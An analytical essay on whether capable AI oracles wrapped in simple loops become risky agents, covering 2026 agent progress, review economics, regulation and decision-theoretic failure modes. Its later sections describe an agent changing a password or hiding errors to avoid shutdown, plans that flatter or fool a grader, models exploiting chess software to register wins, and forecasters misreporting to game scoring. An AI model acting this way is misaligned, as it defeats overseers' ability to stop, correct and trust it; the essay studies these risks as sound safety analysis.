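Other researchers disagree about how general this is. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and reported problems that the trained model could solve but the base model couldn't, however many attempts it had. A high pass@k can also be partly due to luck when the answers are short numbers. Anyone who wants to use the one good answer out of 256 also has to recognise it.

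My reading is that base models contain a lot of what trained models can do, at least for problems with short, checkable answers.

An agent's ability, however, depends largely on its reliability. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Training could therefore turn a useless agent into a valuable one even if it taught the model nothing new and only made its good behaviour more consistent. An agent also can't always try 256 times, since some actions can't be undone.

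The pattern of recent progress also suggests that reinforcement learning matters a good deal. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because developers can check answers automatically. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no external tools and is less like what developers have trained them for. Epoch AI warns that it has only about a year of earlier data for that test, too little to be confident that nothing changed.

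### Agency trained into the weights

*ReAct* had already suggested in 2022 that combining its loop with reinforcement learning could improve the results. Developers have since done this on a large scale. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, call the older systems pipeline-based and the newer ones model-native, and define them with two short formulas:

```
pipeline-based:  a = f(π_θ)
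model-native:    π_agent ≡ π_θ
```

π_θ is the policy contained in the language model, that is, its rule for what to output given what it has seen, and θ stands for its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In a pipeline-based agent, the action a results from hand-written code or prompts f that tell the model when to plan, which tool to use and what to remember. In a model-native agent, the model's own policy is the agent's policy, because training has taught it to do these things itself.

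Sang and colleagues trace the change through a series of models. OpenAI's o1 learned to plan by reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's R1 showed that rewarding only the final result could be enough. OpenAI's o3 learned when to use tools in the middle of its reasoning. Moonshot trained K2 on many artificial examples of tool use, then put it through several stages of reinforcement learning. Systems that research a question on the web changed in the same way. Google's first version followed a carefully designed sequence of searches and then wrote a report, whereas OpenAI trained its version, based on o3, to decide how to conduct the research.

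Developers made the change for two main reasons. The first is that a fixed procedure copes badly with situations its programmer did not foresee. The second is that the internet has many finished reports but few complete records of the searches, dead ends and revisions behind them, and paying experts to produce such records is extremely expensive. Reinforcement learning avoids the need for these records, because developers need only a task and a way to score the outcome. It works less well where nobody can define a good score. Sang and colleagues point out that research reports are hard to judge automatically, and that rewarding results can strengthen false reasoning that happened to lead to a good result.

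Even a model-native agent needs a scaffold of ordinary code to run its commands, and that code can block them. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) argues that reliability depends mainly on this surrounding structure. His example is an agent that looks after the electrical systems of a fleet of vehicles. When a system overheats, a language model proposes a cause and a remedy. Other components check the proposal against known faults, test it in a simulation and allow only reversible changes within fixed limits. If any check fails, the agent takes no action and alerts a person. Nowaczyk and Sang's group describe different functions, since a model can learn how to pursue a task while separate code limits what it can do.

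The move into the weights matters more for premise 5, which concerns a component that has no goals. A base model's probabilities estimate what text comes next. Reinforcement learning on tasks shifts them towards outputs that led to success, so they no longer estimate the contents of any body of writing. This doesn't prove that the model has goals of its own, but an inspector can no longer argue that it has none simply because it is a predictor. The leading agents are therefore only partly cases of an oracle inside an agent, because their developers trained the predictor itself to act.

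This history suggests that people who have an oracle and a loop will not stop there if further training gives them a better agent, which makes the worry behind the argument more serious. But it also means that the success of today's agents doesn't show that a goalless oracle and a short program would have done as well.

### What agents do at the end of 2026

In 2025 the usual measure of AI systems' ability to complete long tasks was the 50% time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined it as the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes people with relevant expertise. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

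Agents now take on longer work, including building AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up the company's research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures. Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate. Each day, a researcher's agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, and more than two thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, on average.

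Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed in 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running finished models). The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's agent, had helped produce important insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

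Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work its Claude models lead. The Rundown AI reports that the share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the figure. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

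Newer models also help the people who work with them. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training script run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study compares whole models, so it can't separate the effect of better prediction from the effect of more reinforcement learning.

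Agents remain weaker where success is hard to check. METR's latest tests, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, include more open-ended work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of capabilities.

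None of this has stopped people from using agents. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside its original audience of software developers. Each week, more than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point. The share of individual users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Inside OpenAI, almost everyone uses Codex, and it has largely replaced ChatGPT for work. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI sells Codex, but the upward trend is hard to doubt.

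Premise 4 is true of existing models. The first popular agent built on GPT-4 appeared within weeks of the model's release, although the agent was barely useful, and agents are now replacing chat at OpenAI, which made chat popular. This doesn't show how people would behave with an oracle so capable that an agent built on it could do irreparable harm. They might be more careful, as Karnofsky expected, and many of today's agents still work under a person's supervision.

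The chess program and the robot arm give Premise 2 good support, but both did narrow jobs with short horizons or with long-range planning supplied from outside. For work that takes a person a day, the evidence comes from models that developers had already trained to act. A direct test would give two teams the same strong base model. One team could add only ordinary code and extra sampling, while the other could also use reinforcement learning, and both would attempt the same day-long tasks. The gap between their results would estimate how much ability developers give up by keeping the model a pure predictor.

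## Whether a system that acts is worth more than answers

Premise 3 is that an agent is worth more to its users than an oracle's answers, and premise 4 is that some users will therefore build one. The best-known defence of both is an essay by Gwern, an independent researcher, which makes two arguments. The first is economic: people want results, and waiting for a person to approve each step is slow. The second is that a system free to choose what to compute, observe and learn from will also become more intelligent. If only the first argument is right, an oracle's owner loses time but gets answers as good as an agent's, whereas if both are right, the answers are worse too.

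### People want outcomes, and review takes time

An answer is usually a means to something else. Gwern points out that a driver wants to arrive, not to have good directions, and that an investor wants a profit, not excellent advice on which share to hold for the next few microseconds.

In Rohin Shah's economic-efficiency argument, people build AI to help them achieve their goals, so they want the person and machine together to pursue those goals well. The machine doesn't have to be goal-directed for this to work, but once it makes much better decisions than the person, the person does best by delegating nearly all of them. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah expects very capable AI to be goal-directed by default for economic reasons like this. He thinks a better design might relieve this economic pressure, because the theory of rational choice doesn't require an intelligent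 system to have goals.

The cost of keeping a person involved is easy to calculate. Suppose a job takes 10 hours of machine work and 2 hours of human review. If the machine work becomes 100 times faster, the job takes 2.1 hours with review and 0.1 hours without. Compared with the original 12 hours, the gain is about 6-fold with review and 120-fold without. The general rule is Amdahl's law:

```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
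```

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that work gets. In this example p is 10/12 and s is 100, so the speed-up is 5.7. The speed-up never exceeds 6, however large s becomes, because the review still takes two hours. The next table gives the average hours per job, including a compromise in which a person reviews one job in ten.

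| Machine speed | Review every job | Review one job in ten | No review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 10 times faster | 3 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 100 times faster | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.01 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

Dropping the review saves a sixth of the time at the original speed, and 95% when the machine is 100 times faster. The temptation to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the machine improves, even if the reviewer is as useful as ever. Genewein and colleagues expect something similar across the economy, where tasks that still need people would become bottlenecks, increasing the pressure to automate them.

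Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, faster software can at most double the firm's trading speed, which would be a crippling limit. Gwern is not surprised that the trading firm Knight Capital got into serious trouble when its software went wrong in 2012, because no firm in that business could have many people involved in its trading decisions and stay profitable.

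Most work is less urgent. A company with enough reviewers can finish any number of reviewed jobs per day, although each one still takes 2.1 hours, so the main cost is wages. At $60 an hour, reviewing a job costs $120. If reviewers catch one serious error in every 50 jobs, the review pays for itself when such an error would cost more than $6,000, ignoring the cost of delay. A parcel company would probably drop the review, while a bridge designer would keep it. Premise 3 is therefore strongest where mistakes cost little or a two-hour delay ruins the result.

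This calculation assumes that the reviewer improves the work, which isn't always true. In "advanced chess", people compete with the help of chess programs. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs but still won games by choosing well among the suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. But chess favours the machine because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. A dispatcher who stops a van from speeding past a school is correcting an omission in the program's goal, which a chess player never has to do.

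Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, published by the research organisation RAND, estimated what agents might be worth to a whole economy. His model compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, it can replace workers and researchers, and its owners can make as many copies as their computers will run. Across many simulations of 2025 to 2045, Agent World's economy grew an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster than Tool World's and ended up roughly three to four times as large.

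The median gap was smaller, at 2.6 points, because some simulations with explosive growth pull the averages up. Over 20 years, the median gap compounds to a ratio of about 1.7. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of simulations, when the agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Sytsma also assumes that the safety problem has been solved and that the transition costs little. More importantly for premise 3, his tools are narrow and his agents are general, so part of the gap comes from generality rather than the ability to act. A very capable general oracle belongs in neither world and could have much more economic value than Sytsma's tools.

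### An agent can choose not to act

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that an agent can always match or beat a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can restrict itself to giving answers. Where acting doesn't help, it does as well as the tool. Where acting helps, it does better. In symbols, if T is the set of policies that only give answers, A is the larger set that also includes policies that act, and V is the value of a policy, then

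```
max over A of V(π)  ≥  max over T of V(π),   because T ⊆ A
```

The mathematics is correct, since adding options can't lower the maximum. But the formula compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may produce neither. Gwern therefore attaches two assumptions. The agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough future to make up for its losses from exploring. Suppose it has to try ten actions, losing 50 on each, to discover one that saves 5 per job. It loses 500 in total and breaks even only after 100 jobs. A company that sends thousands of parcels a day would make this up within a day, but a surgeon with a rare case would not see enough similar cases to do so.

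The proof also requires that V measure what the user wants. Suppose the parcel program's success is measured by its delivery records, and somebody lets it edit them. A false entry now scores 100 at no cost, beating the van's 65, even though the customer gets no parcel. Whether more freedom makes an agent more useful therefore depends on how accurately its owner has specified the goal.

An agent's power to act can be expensive even when unused, because the owner has to protect every account and machine the agent controls from intruders, and an insurer may charge for the risk. These costs could make a tool the better purchase for a task that both do equally well. Gwern acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still think the best tools are as intelligent as the best agents, which is why the essay also has an argument about learning.

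### Acting in order to learn

Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature between 0 and 100 degrees at which a new material fails, to within about a tenth of a degree. If it picks the test temperatures at random in advance, it needs around 1,000 tests. If it chooses each temperature after seeing the last result, halving the remaining range every time, ten tests are enough. Gwern cites the general result for a simple problem of this kind, in which choosing examples this way reduces the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

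The essay gives many examples from machine learning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves in records of human games. It then played against itself, explored positions that never appeared in those records, and went from professional to superhuman strength. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips. A system that learned only from that data would have almost nothing to imitate, but one that could try its best guess and adjust would improve. Conversely, experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a model trained on records of their behaviour may never learn what those mistakes look like.

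Gwern also counts choices inside a program as actions. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on and how long to keep computing. A training program can choose the next examples, and a design program can choose the structure of the next network. This use of "action" is much broader than premise 2's. A base model that concentrates on certain words in a sentence affects nothing outside its own calculation, and if its only output is answers, it is still an oracle. AlphaGo's games against itself ran inside a computer, and its owner could afterwards have used it only to display good moves. A developer can therefore get many of the benefits on Gwern's list and still sell an oracle, though reinforcement learning may affect the model inside it.

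Gwern argues that no sharp boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that a system does better with every further layer it can model and control. This is most convincing for facts that nobody has recorded or can simulate, such as whether a new compound is toxic, because someone has to act in the world to find them out. But an oracle can say which experiment would be most informative, and a technician can run it and report back. The oracle then learns the same thing as the agent, only later. Much of the argument about intelligence is therefore the argument about speed again. The technician's half hour hardly matters if each test takes a week, but if the experiments are programs that run in a millisecond, waiting for a person would waste nearly all the available time.

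Developments since Gwern first published the essay in 2016 partly support it. Gwern already conceded then that reinforcement learning "is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch". Language models acquired most of their general knowledge by predicting text that other people had chosen, a very passive way to learn, and developers then used reinforcement learning to make them better at tasks. A fair test of the remaining claim would give two models the same amount of training computation, let only one choose its data and experiments, and then compare only their answers.

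### When the answer is most of the value

Some answers require almost no action to be useful. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. As Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026), the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it had passed several checking programs. A theorem doesn't need to be carried out, so the ability to send emails or move money would add nothing to this one.

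Review also takes little effort here, because people mainly have to confirm that the statement at the top is the one they meant, while the checkers verify the steps. Reading the proof would be hopeless. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but not why, and an explanation is a large part of what they usually want from a proof.

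It is less clear that an oracle could have found the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he steered the work himself, first on an easier version of the problem and then in a setting that seemed to let him combine two ideas, and that Claude made an important suggestion near the end. That part sounds like a person consulting an adviser. But 17 million lines is probably more Lean than people have ever written, so producing it almost certainly took a program that wrote code, ran the checker, read the errors and tried again. Such a program is an agent, even if it can only affect a folder of proofs. Being able to act on a computer probably helped the system a great deal in finding the proof, but it didn't need to act anywhere else.

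Biology is further from this ideal. A protein design is a string of letters, one for each amino acid, so an oracle can display it as easily as a proof. A model that isn't an agent can produce one by predicting which string would fold into a given shape. But no program can yet check a design as conclusively as Lean checks a proof, so a laboratory has to make the protein and test it. Suppose a round of tests takes seven days and a scientist needs one more day to choose the next designs. An agent that chose them instantly would shorten the cycle from eight days to seven. The agent would become much more valuable only if the laboratory work got faster.

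Genewein and colleagues list several recent results, including a system in which several AI agents hold tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. The agents did the searching, but a hypothesis about a drug is still only an answer. Doctors have to run trials before it helps a patient, and a faster search does not shorten the trials.

How much an agent adds to a forecast depends largely on how long the forecast stays useful. A weather forecast can be valuable without any agent. The model calculates a later state of the atmosphere from the current one, and it has no goal and chooses no actions. Acting can improve its data, for example when an aircraft drops instruments into the part of a hurricane where the forecast is least certain, but people have time to plan such flights. They also have time to decide on an evacuation, and residents may be more willing to leave when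 an accountable official gives the order. A forecast of a share price may be worthless within a second, so its owner will connect it to a program that trades.

Some answers also take so much work to check that it becomes hard to have a person decide whether to act on each one. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI run that found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. A draft patch is an answer, since someone else decides whether to install it. If each patch took two hours to review, a thousand would take one person about a year, while attackers with similar tools looked for the same flaws. The maintainers would have good reason to let a program test and install at least the simpler patches.

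Premise 3 is therefore not true of every task. An agent adds little to a finished proof or a five-day weather forecast, but a great deal to trading or urgent software repair. Premise 4 requires only that agents add a great deal to some tasks, because others can adapt the agents built for those tasks.

### Restraint and its competitors

Competition between developers makes restraint harder. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarised the worry that even if a safe tool is possible, people may not be able to resist building an agent, especially when several organisations are trying to benefit from AI. If one company's tool needs a person for every decision and its rival's agent doesn't, customers with urgent work will tend to choose the rival.

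Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, once argued in a post that competition was a reason to prefer oracles. In 2022 he added a note that the post contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but its arguments are still worth considering. He assumed that somebody had built a very capable and honest oracle. He argued that any safe design will face competition from a more powerful and less safe one. For example, an agent that avoids large side effects will get less done than one that ignores them. People will therefore have to agree on a limit at some point, and they might as well do it when they have oracles, which can already speed up research and advise on designing better oracles or a safe agent.

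This is a good reply to anyone who treats competition as a special weakness of oracles. It doesn't show that an agreement would hold, and Byrnes accepted in the comments that his argument would be moot if no such agreement were possible.

Byrnes thought a rule limiting AI to oracles would be comparatively easy to enforce because it is so simple: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work.) An inspector could check this more easily than a limit on an agent's side effects. But the rule restricts the oracle, and a program could still read the screen and use the answers. The goal in premise 2 is in that program's code, so a workable rule would also have to restrict what reads the screen and how quickly it can ask again.

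Byrnes also thought that an oracle creates a technical barrier for a rogue employee, though probably not a very high one. Someone who steals a cautious agent might only have to delete the code that asks for permission, whereas someone who steals an oracle has to build the agent. The parcel loop suggests that writing this code is hardly a barrier, but restricted access to the oracle could be one. A company that keeps its oracle on its own servers might notice an account that sends thousands of connected queries an hour. Security testers could measure how well this protection works by trying to run a forbidden agent through an ordinary customer account and recording how much it achieves before the company shuts it down.

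*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes putting the limit into law. Aguirre, a physicist, describes the dangerous kind of AI as one that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants governments to prevent it while developers build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. He proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, and heavier regulation for riskier systems. Developers who combine all three properties would face strict legal liability, with exemptions for safer designs. He considers this practical because only a few companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through the supply chain.

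A general oracle fits awkwardly into this scheme. It already has generality and intelligence, and a loop of a few lines of code supplies autonomy. The loop uses almost no computing power, so a meter on the chips could not easily distinguish an oracle that answers a million customers from an agent that asks a million questions. A strict enough cap on computing power would still limit both, though it would also make the oracle less useful. A commenter on Byrnes's post warned that unused computing power could accumulate while controls on chips last, and that AI could then advance very suddenly once somebody evades them. Regulators could learn a lot from a trial in which a company hides an agent among ordinary traffic in a data centre and inspectors try to find it using only the measurements that a treaty would allow.

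Aguirre also argues that companies and countries are racing to build superhuman AI because they expect it to give them power, when it would more likely take power from them. If they came to believe this, they would have much less reason to race, and a treaty would be easier to keep.

In the discussion beneath *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Wei Dai objected that an alternative to goal-directed agents has to be both safe and efficient, and that competitive pressure may push its developers back towards something much like an agent. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less economically efficient, since the expected damage should be subtracted from its value. He accepts that people might build it anyway because they underestimate the danger or are in a race, but he hopes that researchers can convince everyone who matters.

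The difficulty with Shah's point is that the owner of an agent doesn't pay for all of the expected damage. Suppose an agent earns its owner $10 million a year more than a tool would, and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so the world would be better off with the tool. But a company worth $1 billion can lose only that much, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it still gains by using the agent. Strict liability of the kind Aguirre proposes doesn't fully solve this, because a court can't collect more than the company and its insurers have.

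AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, applies similar reasoning to people who care about humanity's survival. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such AI systems are gradually taking power away from people, but one more customer makes very little difference, and few people would pay $9,900 to avoid so small a harm. In another, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model about to be released is the dangerous one. If the developer values humanity's future at ten times their own career, the expected loss is a tenth of a career, and cancelling the project might set their career back by more than that. A developer who expects a rival to release the same system anyway has even less reason to stop.

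Grace's examples depend on small or distant risks. If the developer put the chance of disaster at 30%, the expected loss would be three careers, and even a fairly selfish person would cancel. Shah's hope is therefore realistic if the danger is large, close and widely accepted, but much less realistic if each release adds a small risk that experts dispute. Nearly everyone would also have to be convinced, because premise 4 remains true as long as one capable developer is not.

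The best evidence would come from companies that publicly acknowledge a serious risk in one of their agents while a rival sells something similar. If they kept such agents off the market for years and still attracted customers and investors, competition would be a weaker force than Gwern and Grace suppose. If they released them within months and gave the rival as the reason, persuading companies of the risk would not be enough to restrain them, and restraint would depend on rules that bind the rival too.

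## Why an honest oracle does not make a safe agent

Suppose restraint fails and somebody puts a very capable oracle in a loop. Premise 5 is that the resulting agent has the usual dangers even though the oracle has no goals. An honest oracle would warn people about a dangerous plan if they asked, but the loop only uses it to estimate how likely each action is to succeed, and an honest estimate can be highest for a dangerous action.

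*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a predictor as honest if its probabilities depend on its data, its prior assumptions and the kind of model it is, and not on the consequences of its answers. An honest predictor can still be mistaken. Bengio and colleagues argue that the right training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse, and they acknowledge that their guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent.

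### The off switch

Say a program has an eight-day job, such as moving a company's records to a new system. Each day there is a 1% chance that its operator stops it, perhaps because someone else needs the computers. If nobody stops it, it succeeds 98% of the time, so its overall chance of success is 0.99^8 × 0.98, or about 0.90. The program could also start by changing a password so that nobody can stop it, which raises the chance to 0.98. An honest predictor returns both numbers. If success is worth 100 and changing the password costs 1, the loop compares

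```
start the job:                  0.90 × 100      = 90
change the password, then start: 0.98 × 100 − 1 = 97
```

and changes the password. No line of the code mentions staying in operation, and the predictor has no stake in the result. The instrumental goal belongs to the whole system and appears in neither part alone. The predictor's accuracy even contributes to it, because a worse predictor that returned 0.90 for both plans would have led to the harmless choice. The same arithmetic applies to resources. If borrowing another department's computers without permission raises the chance of success to 0.94, the program will borrow them unless the utility function charges for it.

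This can only happen if changing the password is one of the program's options. The parcel dispatcher with three vehicles has no such option, and a builder who lists every action by hand can leave it out. The danger arises when a language model or an optimiser proposes the plans, which is how a general agent has to work.

The builder could have the utility function subtract 20 points for changing the password, which would lower that plan's score to 77. But the program could also run the job at night, copy itself to other machines, or leave a worrying error out of its daily report. Each of these makes people less likely to stop the program, and nobody can list every plan that does this.

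Penalising the effect would be better. The builder could have the program use the predictor to estimate how likely the operator is to be able to stop it after each plan, and deduct points for any drop. This covers the password and the copies but not the missing error report, because an operator who doesn't know about the problem can still press the button. The builder also needs a baseline, because the operator is less able to intervene while on holiday, and a program that lost points for that would have an incentive to interfere with the holiday.

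Another fix is to compensate the program for being stopped. Suppose a stopped job earns 98 points, the same as the program's expected score for carrying on. Starting the job normally then scores 98 and changing the password scores 97, so the program leaves the password alone. But the compensation has to be about right. At 100 points, the program would do best by provoking the operator into stopping it. Even at 98, it gains nothing by repairing a broken stop button, and the compensation doesn't cover other corrections, such as a cut in the program's budget.

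Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers can't simply write "do not pursue instrumental goals" into an objective, because nobody knows how to characterise such goals formally. They also argue that a trained model never satisfies its objective exactly, so even a perfect specification might not produce the intended behaviour. An agent built from an oracle and a loop partly avoids the second problem, because its goal is a line of code that the builder can read and the loop applies as written. The first problem remains, because the builder still has to know what to write.

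### The plan that looks best

Unlike an ordinary user, the loop also picks the plan with the highest estimate it can get from the predictor. That estimate can be high because the plan is good or because the predictor is wrong.

Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who choose between options by estimating the value of each. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2.0.

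The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ, but the reduction is less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction fixes an error in their simulation and raises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart. In that case, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

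An agent may compare far more than three plans. Suppose it has 1,000, whose true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor's errors are just as large. Both follow a normal distribution. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning estimate averages about 4.6. To find what the plan is really worth, we need the expected true value behind an estimate x:

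```
E[true value | x] = x · σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²)
```

σ_v is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors. Here both are 1, so the formula halves the estimate, and the chosen plan is worth about 2.3.

| Plans compared | Average estimate of the chosen plan | Average true value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
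| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

A wider search makes the gap larger because it gives the program more chances to find an unusually large error. In this example the chosen plan also gets better as the search widens, so the curse doesn't by itself make a wide search harmful. The curse does harm when the program acts on the inflated estimate. If carrying out a plan costs 3, the plan chosen from 1,000 appears to make a profit of 1.6 but on average makes a loss of 0.7.

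Smith and Winkler propose applying an adjustment like the formula above before choosing. When every estimate is equally uncertain, the program still picks the same plan, but the plan's adjusted value is too low to justify giving up 3 for it. When some estimates are less certain than others, the adjustment can change the choice. Suppose a familiar plan has an estimate of 3 with an error of 0.5, and a strange plan has an estimate of 4 with an error of 2. The adjusted values are 2.4 and 0.8, so the program picks the familiar plan. A builder who doesn't know σ_v can infer it from the spread of the estimates, an approach that statisticians call hierarchical. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar hierarchical analysis that the post's author co-wrote and published a year after Smith and Winkler's.

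An ideal honest predictor would not need this remedy, because correct Bayesian probabilities already include the adjustment. Real predictors only approximate those probabilities. Suppose one is accurate for all but one plan in 10,000, and it gives each of those exceptions a 0.999 chance of success when the plan will almost certainly fail. The best of the other plans has a 0.98 chance. Testers who check 1,000 random plans have only about a 10% chance of finding a mistake, and a program that compares ten plans will hardly ever encounter one. But a program that searches a million plans will encounter about 100 and choose one of them nearly every time, even though the predictor is equally honest in all these cases.

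In this last example, more search makes the result worse as well as more disappointing. Maier and colleagues describe mathematical work by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka on when this happens. It depends mainly on whether very large errors are more common than very large true values. If the errors are less common, harder optimisation keeps helping. As they become more common, it stops helping and can then do damage. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general AI systems, because their objectives leave so much out, but they say nobody can know in advance which case applies. Their worry seems excessive for a parcel dispatcher, but more reasonable for a program that searches every plan someone could write down.

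### Plans that fool the grader

Even a perfect predictor doesn't fix a utility function that measures the wrong thing. Suppose a builder can't define a good outcome and instead scores each plan by the mark out of ten that the operations manager will give it after reading the final report. This works well when the program chooses among a handful of sensible plans. If it can search every possible plan and report, it will find some that get a ten by flattering the manager, hiding the losses in an appendix, or being too long for anyone to check. The predictor correctly forecasts a ten for each. A better predictor makes the problem worse, because it forecasts more accurately which reports will fool the manager.

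A more careful grader would be harder to fool, but the search would then look for plans that fool it, so one part of the program would in effect be searching for flaws in another. An alarm for suspicious plans has the same weakness, because the search would also look for plans that don't trigger it.

Simple goals have the same problem, since a program can scan parcels as delivered without sending them out. Maier and colleagues cite a real example in which researchers told reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Those models had learned to act through reinforcement learning, so they aren't honest predictors in a loop, but the gap between the recorded result and a real win is the same.

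The criticism applies to programs that choose the highest-scoring plan from an enormous range. A person who picks the best of three job offers also makes mistakes, but is unlikely to come across an offer that exploits a weakness in their judgement. A builder could similarly limit the search, or have the program choose at random among fairly good plans, as a quantilizer does.

### Forecasts that nobody checks

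So far the predictor has stayed honest. Putting it in a loop can also remove its incentive to be.

Developers can encourage honest forecasts with a scoring rule, which scores a forecaster by the probability it assigned to what happened. Under a strictly proper rule, it gets the highest expected score only by reporting its real beliefs. This works for tomorrow's weather because everyone will see it. But when a forecast guides a choice, people see only the result of the action they take. If a manager hires one of two developers, nobody finds out whether the other would have finished on time.

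Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 how a forecaster can exploit this. In their example, which Hudson (2024) repeats in *Joint Scoring Rules*, a manager chooses between two developers. The first has a 50% chance of finishing on time and the second a 25% chance. The manager hires whichever developer has the better forecast, and the forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result.

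- If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires the first developer, and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69.
- If the forecaster gives the first developer only 20%, the manager hires the second. The forecast for the second was honest, so the expected score is 0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75, or −0.56.

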